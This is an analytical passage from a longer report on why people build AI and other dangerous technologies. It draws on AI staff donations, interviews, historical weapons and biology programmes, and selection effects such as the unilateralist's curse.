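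The people who do give are unusual in other ways. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that many of OpenAI's largest donors appear to work on AI safety. It also suggests that effective altruism, which encourages people to give money where it will do the most good, has influenced donors at both companies. Very high pay makes large gifts easier. Foreigners without permanent residence cannot legally donate, which excludes many researchers. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions" with money and, presumably, job security.

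The number of donors is a better guide to what staff believe than the amount of money, because a few very large gifts dominate the totals. In a later count by Transformer, Anthropic's staff and founders had given $5.29 million to candidates and groups involved in AI politics, but six people, including Amodei, gave more than three quarters of it. Engineers at Google DeepMind gave at least $320,000 to federal races, and one person gave $250,000 of that.

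The records can also mislead readers about what a donation means. According to a news article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, both networks support some safeguards and share some positions on protecting children online. Leading the Future told Fortune that it favours regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. A gift to Bores therefore probably expresses support for stronger rules, including state ones, rather than just for having some regulation.

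Party loyalty also makes it harder to infer beliefs about AI from donations. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing* counted donations from April to June 2026 and found that staff at five AI companies gave mostly to Democrats. The outlet is conservative, but it used official filings. Many of these donors might have supported a Democrat who never mentioned AI. Employees at Elon Musk's xAI gave only $1,641 in total, far too little to infer their views from.

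### Whether regulation suits Anthropic

Anthropic's staff might support regulation because it would help their employer. *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's.

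When regulation helps large companies, it is usually because complying takes a smaller share of their revenue. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. But the laws Bores and Wiener wrote apply mainly to the largest developers, so this would not help Anthropic much against small rivals. More plausibly, Anthropic would benefit because it already does much of what such laws require. Complying would then cost a less careful competitor more, and the laws would make Anthropic's reputation for safety more valuable to customers. Its employees own shares, so they would benefit as well.

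By Transformer's count, Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action. The company says it wants flexible rules that demand "real transparency from the companies building the most powerful AI models", which would include Anthropic. The donations fit either explanation, and both could be right.

The OpenAI employees' donations are more informative. The employees presumably own shares in their company, as Brockman does, yet they gave to the other side. If Bores's policies would hurt OpenAI, they gave against their financial interest. Commercial interest doesn't explain Brockman's donation if those policies would help established companies in general, unless he expected other benefits from it. The employees usually gave up little money, though. The 16 who supported Bores directly gave about $5,400 each, which may be under 1% of a year's pay at a frontier company. They were also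 publicly opposing their president, and some may have thought this would hurt their careers.

Of the three arguments, the donations count mostly against the freedom argument, because donors who want stronger rules evidently do not think people should build AI without asking permission. The donations are not evidence about open weights. They are compatible with the duty argument, since someone can think a careful company should build AI and also want laws to restrain careless ones.

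### What staff say in private

Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that she had interviewed researchers at frontier AI companies about their hopes and fears for AI. She asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old who gets average grades and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Sun concluded that most people she knows in the industry expect AI to eliminate many jobs within a few years, whatever they believe about the longer term. She added that it is not uncommon for researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%.

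She then asked why they were building it. The most common answer was the hope that AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from jobs they dislike. Others thought that somebody would build superintelligence regardless. As Sun describes their reasoning, someone at Anthropic may worry about the consequences but expect OpenAI, xAI and Google to carry on if Anthropic stopped. That person may then decide it is better to be involved and make the technology safer, and think "might as well get my bag", meaning secure a share of the money.

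The wish for money did not necessarily produce the sense of duty, because someone who sincerely believed that AI was inevitable would have good reasons both to make it safer and to earn money to protect their family from it. Sun's account of staff motives contains little about personal sovereignty or open weights, as one would expect at companies that keep their best models closed. This suggests that the argument from openness is more common among people who work elsewhere.

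A much smaller group did not mind if humans lost control. At a conference, someone told Sun that he worried less about what would happen to people than about the question "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Another person was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Both were prominent in the AI world, but Sun does not identify them as employees of frontier companies, and she doesn't think such views are common at those companies.

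Qureshi, who interviewed Sun, suspected that some of this was posturing. Sun agreed that people often joke about a "permanent underclass", but she had met many young workers who took jobs at AI companies because they feared ending up in one. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that about half of the students in her cohort had decided to finish early and join these companies. People who change careers because of a belief probably hold it at least in part, although high salaries would have attracted some of them anyway.

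Sun hasn't said how many people she interviewed or which companies they came from. People who agree to talk for an hour about the future of AI may have thought about it more than their colleagues. She also told Qureshi that she probably wouldn't build a technology she considered so dangerous, and this may have affected which answers she found striking. Her interviews are still more useful than another essay by a founder, because the people she interviewed had only her to impress.

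### Researchers in China

Sun also spent two weeks in China, where she talked to people in the AI industry and to others, including relatives. She found much the same determinism as in Silicon Valley, but more resignation. Her relatives could hardly imagine protesting against AI in a country whose government strongly supports it, and people worried that if they did not use AI, someone who did would take their jobs. She mostly described the public, so her account does not compare Chinese and American researchers.

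Other visitors have compared Chinese researchers with their American counterparts. The newsletter Interconnected reports that few of the young people interviewed at Chinese laboratories philosophised about the effects of their work on society. Several researchers at different laboratories defined artificial general intelligence as AI that "can replace me", and seemed more curious than worried about this. *Mandate of AI*, an essay by a writer who grew up in China, describes researchers there as intensely focused on the technology, and says they did not seem to share the American researchers' belief that it was their job to think through the fate of humanity.

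If this is right, people can build advanced AI without believing they have a duty to. The duty argument would then be partly a product of Silicon Valley, where researchers talk constantly about the danger and so have more to justify. But the evidence is thin. Both writers describe a nine-day trip at the end of April 2026, so they may well have been in the same group and met the same people. Young employees may also have been careful about what they said to foreign visitors, especially about government policy.

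### What is known about each group

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies. The surveys of researchers include some of these staff but do not report their answers separately. Donation records, interviews and petitions such as Not Divided cover only people who chose to take part.

| Group | Best evidence | What it suggests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
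| Technology founders | Broockman and colleagues, about 600 people in 2017 | Nearly 80% opposed tight regulation, but few wanted a minimal state | Questions about AI, openness and duty, and anything recent |
| Founders and executives of AI companies | Essays, interviews and donations | All three arguments have prominent supporters, who disagree about regulation | Private views, and a count |
| Staff at frontier companies | Mission Local and Transformer on donations; Sun's interviews | Active donors mostly favour AI regulation; hope and inevitability are common reasons for staying | A random sample |
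| AI researchers in general | Grace and colleagues; Pew | Many see a serious risk, and they are divided about speed | Their reasons for doing the work |
| Independent developers | Interviews by Linåker and colleagues and by Widder and colleagues | Motives range from wider access to shared costs, and some expect the technology to arrive anyway | Any estimate of how common each motive is |
| Researchers in China | Interconnected; *Mandate of AI* | They may talk less about humanity's fate | Independent visits and a systematic sample |

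## How builders of other dangerous technologies justified their work

Most of the six groups examined here, all involved with other dangerous technologies, justified their work by reasons other than freedom, and these reasons seem to depend a good deal on whom they worked for. This suggests that dangerous work does not in general attract ideologies of freedom. The six groups were chosen because they left enough evidence to check: the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the scientists who argued over the hydrogen bomb, American weapons designers in the 1980s, Soviet biological weapons staff, researchers who altered bird flu, and activists who spread encryption and printable guns.

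### The first atomic bombs

Many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, the US government's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany would build one first. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, wrote in a 1985 memoir that he had "convinced" himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation, and that he never imagined they would use it, even against the Germans (reproduced in Miller, 2005, *leaving manhatten project*). He had this reason before he began the research, although the word "convinced" suggests that he had to talk himself into it.

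In *Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the memoir, Rotblat describes how he lost this reason. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Towards the end of the year it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

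Rotblat later asked colleagues who had also been motivated by the threat from Germany why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. His own departure had little chance of influencing anyone, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to explain it. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

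Robert Oppenheimer gave a longer list of motives in November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director of Los Alamos. His *Farewell, Los Alamos*, which the laboratory republished in 2023, mentions fear of the enemy, curiosity and a sense of adventure. Some people had thought the world should learn what was possible so that it could deal with it, and others had felt the bomb was less likely to lead to disaster in the United States than anywhere else. Oppenheimer believed all of these reasons and thought he had given each of them himself. But he said they had built the bomb in the end because it was "an organic necessity", since scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and so cannot stop such a thing.

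This last reason explains much better than the others why so few people left when Germany dropped out of the race. It would also justify building almost anything. At the 1954 hearing over his security clearance, which he lost, Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

In his 1945 speech, Oppenheimer appealed to freedom to defend scientists' "almost unanimous resistance" to control and secrecy, not to justify the bomb. Congress was then debating a bill with heavy penalties for scientists who broke secrecy rules. Oppenheimer thought nobody could be a scientist without wanting to share knowledge with anyone interested. But he also proposed "that no bombs be made", along with an international commission on atomic energy and exchanges of scientists between countries.

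Other dissenters objected to how the government might use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, American scientists argued over whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, told the US Atomic Energy Commission that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed such an effort. Six of them wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite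 other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing methods would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

The majority, who knew the technology as well as anyone, also rejected the duty argument that the United States had to build the weapon because the Soviets might build it first. They wrote that an American programme wouldn't deter the Soviets, and that the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

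They weren't opposed to all weapons work, since the same report asked for greater efforts to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield. Their opposition to the Super was also less firm than it sounds. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear in discussion that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". He also told the hearing that the report's tone would have been different if the committee had known in 1949 about the much better design that appeared in 1951. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and Fermi spent part of that year helping with the calculations. Hans Bethe, who had campaigned against the Super, eventually worked on it too, partly because he thought somebody else would do it if he didn't.

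Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's best-known advocate, argued that the United States could not afford to let the Soviet Union get ahead. He had some reason to fear communism, having lived as a boy through Hungary's short-lived communist government of 1919. But he had been working on the bomb since 1942, when the enemy was Germany, so the Soviet threat can't have first attracted him to it. In July 1945 he wrote to the physicist Leo Szilard that he did the work because it interested him, and that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work but could not get him into it. The letter is good evidence of his motives because he wrote it privately, at the time, and did not flatter himself.

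Neither side claimed that scientists should be free to build what they liked. Teller wrote in 1950 that the American people and their representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Jerrold Zacharias testified that wars are evil but that people don't have time for the question of morality when they are working out how to fight (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

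### Weapons designers at Livermore

Teller helped found a second American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. The best account of its staff is *Nuclear Rites*, a study by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson from the end of the Cold War. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that Gusterson had been an antinuclear activist until he debated a Livermore scientist who impressed him, and that he moved to the town three years later, in 1987.

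He had no security clearance and could enter only the laboratory's cafeteria, so he shared houses with employees, went to their churches and joined their sports teams. A scientist whose son he knew introduced him to five colleagues, who introduced him to others. This method probably missed people who were isolated or unhappy at the laboratory, but it reached dozens who had never written an essay about their motives.

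In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a later talk, Gusterson says that more of the scientists were liberal than conservative and that some had protested against the Vietnam War. He had expected right-wing Republicans. About 70% of the scientists were active Christians. They shared the belief that nuclear weapons kept the peace through deterrence and that nobody would ever use them. In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson recalled one designer telling him that work on conventional weapons would be immoral. Most of the scientists also thought that Western countries were stable enough to have nuclear weapons and that countries such as Iran were not.

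Few of the weapons scientists mentioned deterrence when Gusterson asked why they had taken the job. They talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers. They may have already believed in deterrence and thought it too obvious to mention, or they may have come to rely on it later, when others asked them to defend their work. They valued freedom mainly as a working condition, since the laboratory spared them university grant applications and industry restrictions. They did not use it to justify the weapons.

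Public dissent was rare. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* names one public dissenter in the debate over nuclear testing, the veteran designer Ray Kidder, who told Congress that the country could keep its weapons reliable without tests. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) describes another scientist who wet himself in terror at a nuclear explosion and eventually stopped working on the weapons. Private doubt may have been more common than anyone realised. People repeatedly told Gusterson he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues didn't.

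### Soviet biological weapons

Ken Alibek was two months from graduating as a Soviet military doctor in April 1975 when a recruiter offered him secret work that had "something to do with biological defense". He rose to become second in command of Biopreparat, an agency that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front, and moved to the United States in 1992. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how he learned what the work was for at his first post, where a KGB officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons but that "we believe that the Americans are lying". The interview took five minutes, and Alibek says no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

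The state therefore supplied the justification after Alibek had taken the job. He accepted it easily, because his teachers had told him since childhood that the capitalist world wanted to destroy the Soviet Union. He still had doubts, as did his friend Vladimir Rumyantsev, who drank heavily and asked him, "Kan, we're doctors! How can we do this?" Nobody in Alibek's training group left, but after about four months he got his father to ask the minister of defence for a transfer. The minister replied that the country could not spare him, and Alibek began to feel proud instead of trapped. He also enjoyed the research, and admits he could not reconcile this with knowing that it might kill people.

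The claim about the Americans had some basis. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises research by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. But in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Alibek says he came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials knew the truth and used the story to create a sense of urgency. If he was right, the leaders used the argument strategically, while their staff sincerely believed it.

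Alibek is not an entirely reliable witness. The New York Review of Books consulted experts who thought his figure for smallpox production, 80 to 100 tons a year, was improbably high. A British inspector who had seen the anthrax factory said it could have made two tons a day of spores suspended in water, but not of dried spores. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that Alibek was raising money for a drug factory and hoped to sell its products to the US government's emergency stockpile. This gave him a financial reason to make the biological threat sound large.

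None of this gives Alibek an obvious motive to invent the KGB officer or Rumyantsev's distress, though a man who made weapons for 17 years might well prefer to remember that he had been deceived and had tried to leave. His experience may also be unrepresentative. Zilinskas notes that former staff have testified only about the supposedly civilian part of the programme, and that the Ministry of Defence ran a larger part in strict secrecy. One of Alibek's colleagues, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme, a much greater risk than asking for a transfer.

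### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The original virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people. Fouchier and Kawaoka both worked at universities and had funding from the US National Institutes of Health.

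Their main justification was a duty to prepare for a natural pandemic. If scientists knew which mutations let the virus spread, health officials could watch for them in birds and test vaccines in advance. Kawaoka wrote in Nature in January 2012 that it would be irresponsible not to study how the virus might become transmissible, since this could happen in nature anyway. His argument resembles the claim that someone else will build AI, except that the alternative here is natural mutation, which may never make the virus transmissible. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch later argued that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the researchers feared, and that officials did not monitor birds closely enough to use the results.

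Arguments from freedom became prominent when others tried to restrict publication. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked both teams to leave the details of their methods out of their papers. Defenders replied that censorship would slow research that saved lives. The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish. He refused to apply at first, then gave in under protest. His employer went to court over the principle, and in 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. By then, both papers had appeared in full, because the board had reversed its advice.

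In January 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka also joined 37 other flu researchers in announcing a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. The pause delayed their own work, so it went somewhat against their interests. But they said they needed the time to explain the benefits of the research, and they may have feared that governments would impose stricter limits if they carried on.

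### Cypherpunks and Cody Wilson

The cypherpunks, who began meeting in California in 1992, wanted to spread strong encryption so that governments could not read people's messages or trace their payments. Timothy May, one of the founders, had retired from the chip company Intel in his thirties with enough money not to need a job. In "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto", written in 1988, he predicted that encryption would greatly weaken the state's power to tax and regulate. He conceded that many of the state's objections would be valid, since anonymous markets might even trade in assassinations. May thought freedom was worth this danger, and he did not claim a duty to limit it.

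Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, applied the same ideas to weapons. In May 2013 his group, Defense Distributed, published plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told him to take them down. He later sued, arguing that the files were speech. Wilson called himself a crypto-anarchist, and he designed the pistol largely to prove that governments could no longer control who had a gun. His group also sold a machine for making metal gun parts from 2014, but he had announced his beliefs before he had that business to protect.

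Both groups met opposition from within their own fields. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist and encryption expert, defended a government plan to keep spare keys to encrypted phones. The company that had leased Wilson a printer took it back after learning of his plans, and another company removed designs for gun parts from its file-sharing website.

George Hotz follows in the cypherpunks' tradition, though he thinks individuals need their own AI for protection as well as privacy. Personal sovereignty was the purpose of all their work, so it would make little sense to say that they adopted their belief in it to excuse the work.

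### Whether the justification follows the employer

| Group | Employer | Main justification | When they adopted it | Who dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project scientists | US government | A duty to beat Germany, then curiosity and ending the war | Before the work in Rotblat's case; many changed reasons during it | Rotblat left; Franck's committee opposed a surprise attack |
| Hydrogen bomb advocates | US government | A duty to stay ahead of the Soviet Union | After the work began in Teller's case | Oppenheimer's committee; Bethe at first |
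| Livermore designers | A laboratory with federal funding | Deterrence keeps the peace | Unclear; few gave it as a reason for joining | Kidder, on testing; one scientist who stopped |
| Soviet biological weapons staff | Soviet government | A duty to match the Americans | After arrival, in Alibek's case | Rumyantsev in private; Pasechnik defected |
| Bird flu researchers | Universities, with public money | A duty to prepare for a pandemic, and freedom to publish | Freedom became prominent after others tried to restrict publication | Lipsitch and other scientists |
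| Cypherpunks and Wilson | Mostly themselves | Freedom from the state | Before the work | Denning; 3D-printing companies |

These cases give little support to the general claim that dangerous work attracts ideologies of freedom. Only the last group used freedom as its main justification, and its inventions were probably the least dangerous. The four groups that worked for a state appealed mainly to duty, even when their members disliked secrecy or had joined out of curiosity.

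In two cases, people who worked on much the same technology for different employers justified it differently. This suggests that employment explains the pattern better than danger does, even though states built the deadliest weapons. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British government's codebreaking agency, discovered the principle of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before the academics whose work the cypherpunks relied on. They kept it secret until 1997. One of them, James Ellis, explained in an internal paper that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. In the case of firearms, Mikhail Kalashnikov said he had designed his rifle to defend his country, while Wilson published a pistol design to defy his government.

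Another possibility is that people appeal to freedom whenever someone tries to stop them. This fits Oppenheimer in 1945, the flu researchers in 2012 and Wilson in 2013, and a state seldom tries to stop its own weapons programme. Livermore is an exception, because a ban on nuclear tests threatened its main product. The laboratory argued that without tests nobody could be sure ageing weapons would work, not that scientists should be free to experiment. This supports the link between people's justifications and their employer, but it is weaker evidence about sincerity, because a laboratory that depends on Congress for money has good reason to talk about national security whatever its staff believe.

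The link is still much weaker than it looks in the table. If we leave out the flu researchers, whose case is mixed, and count Wilson separately from the cypherpunks, two of the six groups worked privately, and only those two relied on freedom to justify their work. There are 15 ways to choose two groups from six, so this match would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That figure is too low because the groups are not independent. Oppenheimer belongs to two of them, Teller helped to found the laboratory of a third, and Wilson borrowed his ideas from the cypherpunks.

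The choice of groups is a bigger problem. The cypherpunks and Wilson became famous because they preached freedom, so they were bound to fit the pattern. Other private inventors of weapons gave different reasons. Richard Gatling, who patented his rapid-firing gun in 1862, later wrote that he had hoped it would allow smaller armies and so reduce deaths from battle and disease. Alfred Nobel hoped that sufficiently terrible explosives would make nations give up war. Both sold to governments, though Nobel also had other customers, and their reasons sound much more like Livermore's than Wilson's. Builders' reasons may therefore depend on whom they need to persuade rather than on whether they work for a state.

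Much of the evidence also comes from people who had left the work. Rotblat published his account 40 years after he sailed for Britain, and Alibek wrote his as an exile. People who stayed and never regretted it had less reason to write a confession, which may make doubt look more common than it was. Teller's letter and Gusterson's interviews are better in this respect because they record what people said while they were still doing the work. Those people mentioned interest in the problems and pleasant working conditions more than any ideology.

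The employer pattern fits independent AI developers such as Weidmann fairly well, since he works for himself and appeals to freedom. It fits founders such as Dario Amodei badly. He runs a private company, but his warning against leaving AI to authoritarian powers closely resembles the feeling Oppenheimer described among government scientists, that the bomb was safer in the United States than anywhere else. Amodei may be more like Gatling and Nobel, since he too needs governments to accept what his company makes.

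## Selection and shared culture

Builders of dangerous technologies have tended to justify their work with reasons that suited their employers. This could happen without any of them adjusting their beliefs to fit the job, if the only people who applied already approved of the work.

### Temperament

Some of this sorting may begin long before anyone applies for a job, if the same temperament draws people to both computers and libertarian ideas. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) compared 11,994 self-described libertarians with liberals and conservatives on 16 measures. The full sample was 157,804 Americans who visited a website offering psychological questionnaires between 2007 and 2011.

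Libertarians valued liberty more than liberals or conservatives did, and cared less about preventing harm. They reported less empathy and a stronger dislike of being told what to do. They also scored highest on "systemizing", the drive to work out the rules that govern a system, and were the only group to score higher on it than on empathizing.

Libertarians differed from liberals much less in systemizing than in values. They scored 2.56 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) above liberals in support for economic liberty, but only 0.49 above them in systemizing. Part of the systemizing gap arose because 80% of the libertarians were men, compared with about half of the liberals. Among men, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen libertarian man would outscore a randomly chosen liberal man about 56% of the time.

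Technical workers resemble libertarians in this respect. In *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences* (2018), Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues analysed questionnaires from more than 670,000 people, mostly in Britain. Those who worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than others on systemizing and about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on empathy.

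Neither study tested whether people who work in computing are more libertarian, and two modest correlations would imply only a weak link. Suppose systemizing has a correlation of 0.2 with both technical work and libertarian views. If nothing else connects technical work to libertarian views, the correlation between them is 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), too small to notice in an ordinary office. The effect could be larger among founders if they are extreme systemizers, because small differences in averages matter more at the extremes. A gap of 0.22 standard deviations roughly doubles the share of men who score at least three standard deviations above the liberal average.

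The chain may not hold everywhere. *Characterizing Chinese undergraduate students' empathizing-systemizing profiles* found no significant link between students' profiles and the subjects they chose, perhaps because many chose for practical reasons. *Does the Field of Study Influence Students' Political Attitudes?* (Fischer, Kauder and colleagues, 2015) found that new engineering students in Germany were about as sympathetic to classical liberalism as the average student. Temperament may help explain why the freedom argument appeals to hackers like George Hotz, but it does little to explain why people accept the arguments from openness or duty.

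### Who starts an AI company

People who expect AI to cause a disaster have a reason not to found an AI company. Yet *If Anyone Builds It* documents several founders saying they take the possibility seriously. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

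Founders probably have to think AI will be safer, or at least no more dangerous, if they build it, but they don't have to think it is safe. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20%. One thinks her company would reduce it to 18%, and the other thinks his would raise it to 22%. If both care about the risk, only the first will start a company, so we should expect founders to think their companies reduce the risk even if people in general are evenly divided on whether their own would.

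Fear of catastrophe may also deter developers less than one would expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe would hurt both competitors, whoever caused it, so a developer who waits is still exposed to the other's mistakes. If the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a developer deploys or waits, only the prize affects the choice. Tan concludes that rational competitors may deploy even when they expect the result to be bad for them overall.

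This holds only if waiting does almost nothing to reduce the danger, and it applies to a race that has already begun. Tan contrasts it with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's finding that, before a race begins, both sides can stably hold back if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fear should therefore have kept more people out of AI development in 2010 than it does now, and recent founders may be about as frightened as those who refuse to take part.

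### The unilateralist's curse

A group can do something harmful even if every member means well and none is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member can act alone, because the decision then rests with whoever is most optimistic.

Suppose ten people could each start a project whose true value to the world is −1, meaning it would do slight harm. None of them knows this, so each makes an independent estimate that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 2, and starts the project if the estimate is above zero.

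1. Zero is half a standard deviation above the true value, so each person has a 31% chance of thinking the project is worthwhile.
2. The chance that all ten hold back is about 0.69<sup>10</sup>, or 2.5%, so the chance that at least one acts is 97.5%.
3. Those who act expect the project to be worth about +1.3 on average.

On average, about three of the ten people would start a company. A journalist who interviewed only those founders would find them sincere, well-meaning and unanimous, but would miss the seven or so people who didn't start one.

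If the project's true value were +1, somebody would still almost certainly start it, and those who did would expect about +2.0. So the founding of an AI company is only weak evidence about whether it was a good idea. In both cases the founders are too optimistic, and an outsider should discount their estimates without accusing them of anything.

Founders could make the same correction themselves. Bostrom and colleagues advise each person to ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because that person's decision matters only in that case. In one of their examples, someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four should require about 1.

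"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" illustrates the curse with Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but it took only one person who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

### Where the model fits badly

The ten people in the example decide alone, but the result changes a lot if they share their estimates. The average of ten independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so it has about a 6% chance of being above zero. A majority vote works about as well. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at Asilomar in February 1975.

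AI researchers discuss the dangers constantly, but they have no procedure for combining their judgements and no duty to accept the result. Discussion can also make their mistakes more alike. If all ten people relied on the same essay and made exactly the same error, the chance of anyone acting would fall to 31%, but if one acted, all ten would, and none would object.

In the model, a project also has the same value whoever carries it out. Founders who accept the duty argument believe the value depends on who builds AI, and they aren't deciding whether the world should have it. But the curse can still apply to their decision to start a company. Nobody knows whether one more careful company makes things better, and the people most likely to found one are those who overestimate how careful they will be or underestimate how much they will speed up their rivals.

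Another difficulty is deciding who the ten people are. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a project only because they judged it harmful years ago and so never acquired the means. A student who avoided machine learning for this reason will never run an AI laboratory. A vote among the heads of AI companies would therefore leave out many of those most likely to vote no.

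An accelerationist could object that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that even if defiance has done more good than harm so far, this may be because other pressures made people too timid. The founders of AI companies are probably not too timid, so those past successes may not justify defiance by them.

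### Leaving and starting again

Selection continues after people join. Suppose half of a company's staff and half of its recruits are worried about the work, and that each year 20% of the worried and 5% of the others leave. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, the worried share will fall to about 35% after five years and eventually to 20%. This would happen without anyone changing their mind, though it would look as if the company had persuaded its staff not to worry. The real rates are unknown, and some worried people stay because they hope to make the technology safer.

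Some of those who leave start a rival company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI around the end of 2020 for what Amodei says were safety reasons. The split moved some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers to a company founded on their view. People at Anthropic unsurprisingly accept the duty argument, since those who rejected it had little reason to go there. Someone who thought that nobody should build AI systems like theirs would have joined neither company.

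There is some evidence that the founders worried about AI before they had a stake in the company. Amodei and Chris Olah, another co-founder, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when both worked at Google. But many people worry about AI without wanting to compete at the frontier. The belief that suits Anthropic is that worried people *should* compete, and a paper about technical problems doesn't show that Amodei and Olah already believed this. Ambition could also explain why the founders left to start Anthropic, since leaving let them run a company instead of working for one.

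This kind of sorting tends to increase the number of AI developers. OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google, and Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. If each group of dissenters starts a company, disagreement about safety leads to more competition, even if every group sincerely believes it is the careful one.

### What newcomers learn

Newcomers soon learn which opinions will lose them respect. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become almost a slur for anyone who wants to slow AI down. It suggests a passive pessimist who would have banned the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. People admire those who build something disruptive, and some start-ups advertise how little they care about disapproval. Cluely's slogan was "Cheat on everything", and Mechanize announced that it would automate all human labour.

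Sun thinks the insult mainly affects which careers talented young people choose. If caution marks someone as an unserious builder, a graduate who might have worked on safety may choose to make models more capable instead. This is also a form of selection, but culture produces it. She thinks technical safety research is less vulnerable, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have made worrying about AI respectable. Her account is one journalist's observation, and nobody seems to have measured how many careers the insult has changed.

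The fear of ridicule can also mislead people about what their colleagues think. Suppose that 40 of a newcomer's 100 colleagues are worried but only ten of them admit it, while the other 60 talk freely. Of the 70 people who speak, only ten, or about 14%, will express worry. If the newcomer reasonably treats colleagues' opinions as evidence, he or she will conclude that the danger is smaller than the whole group believes. The weapons scientists whom Hugh Gusterson studied at Livermore made a similar mistake when each thought that the others never considered the ethics of their work.

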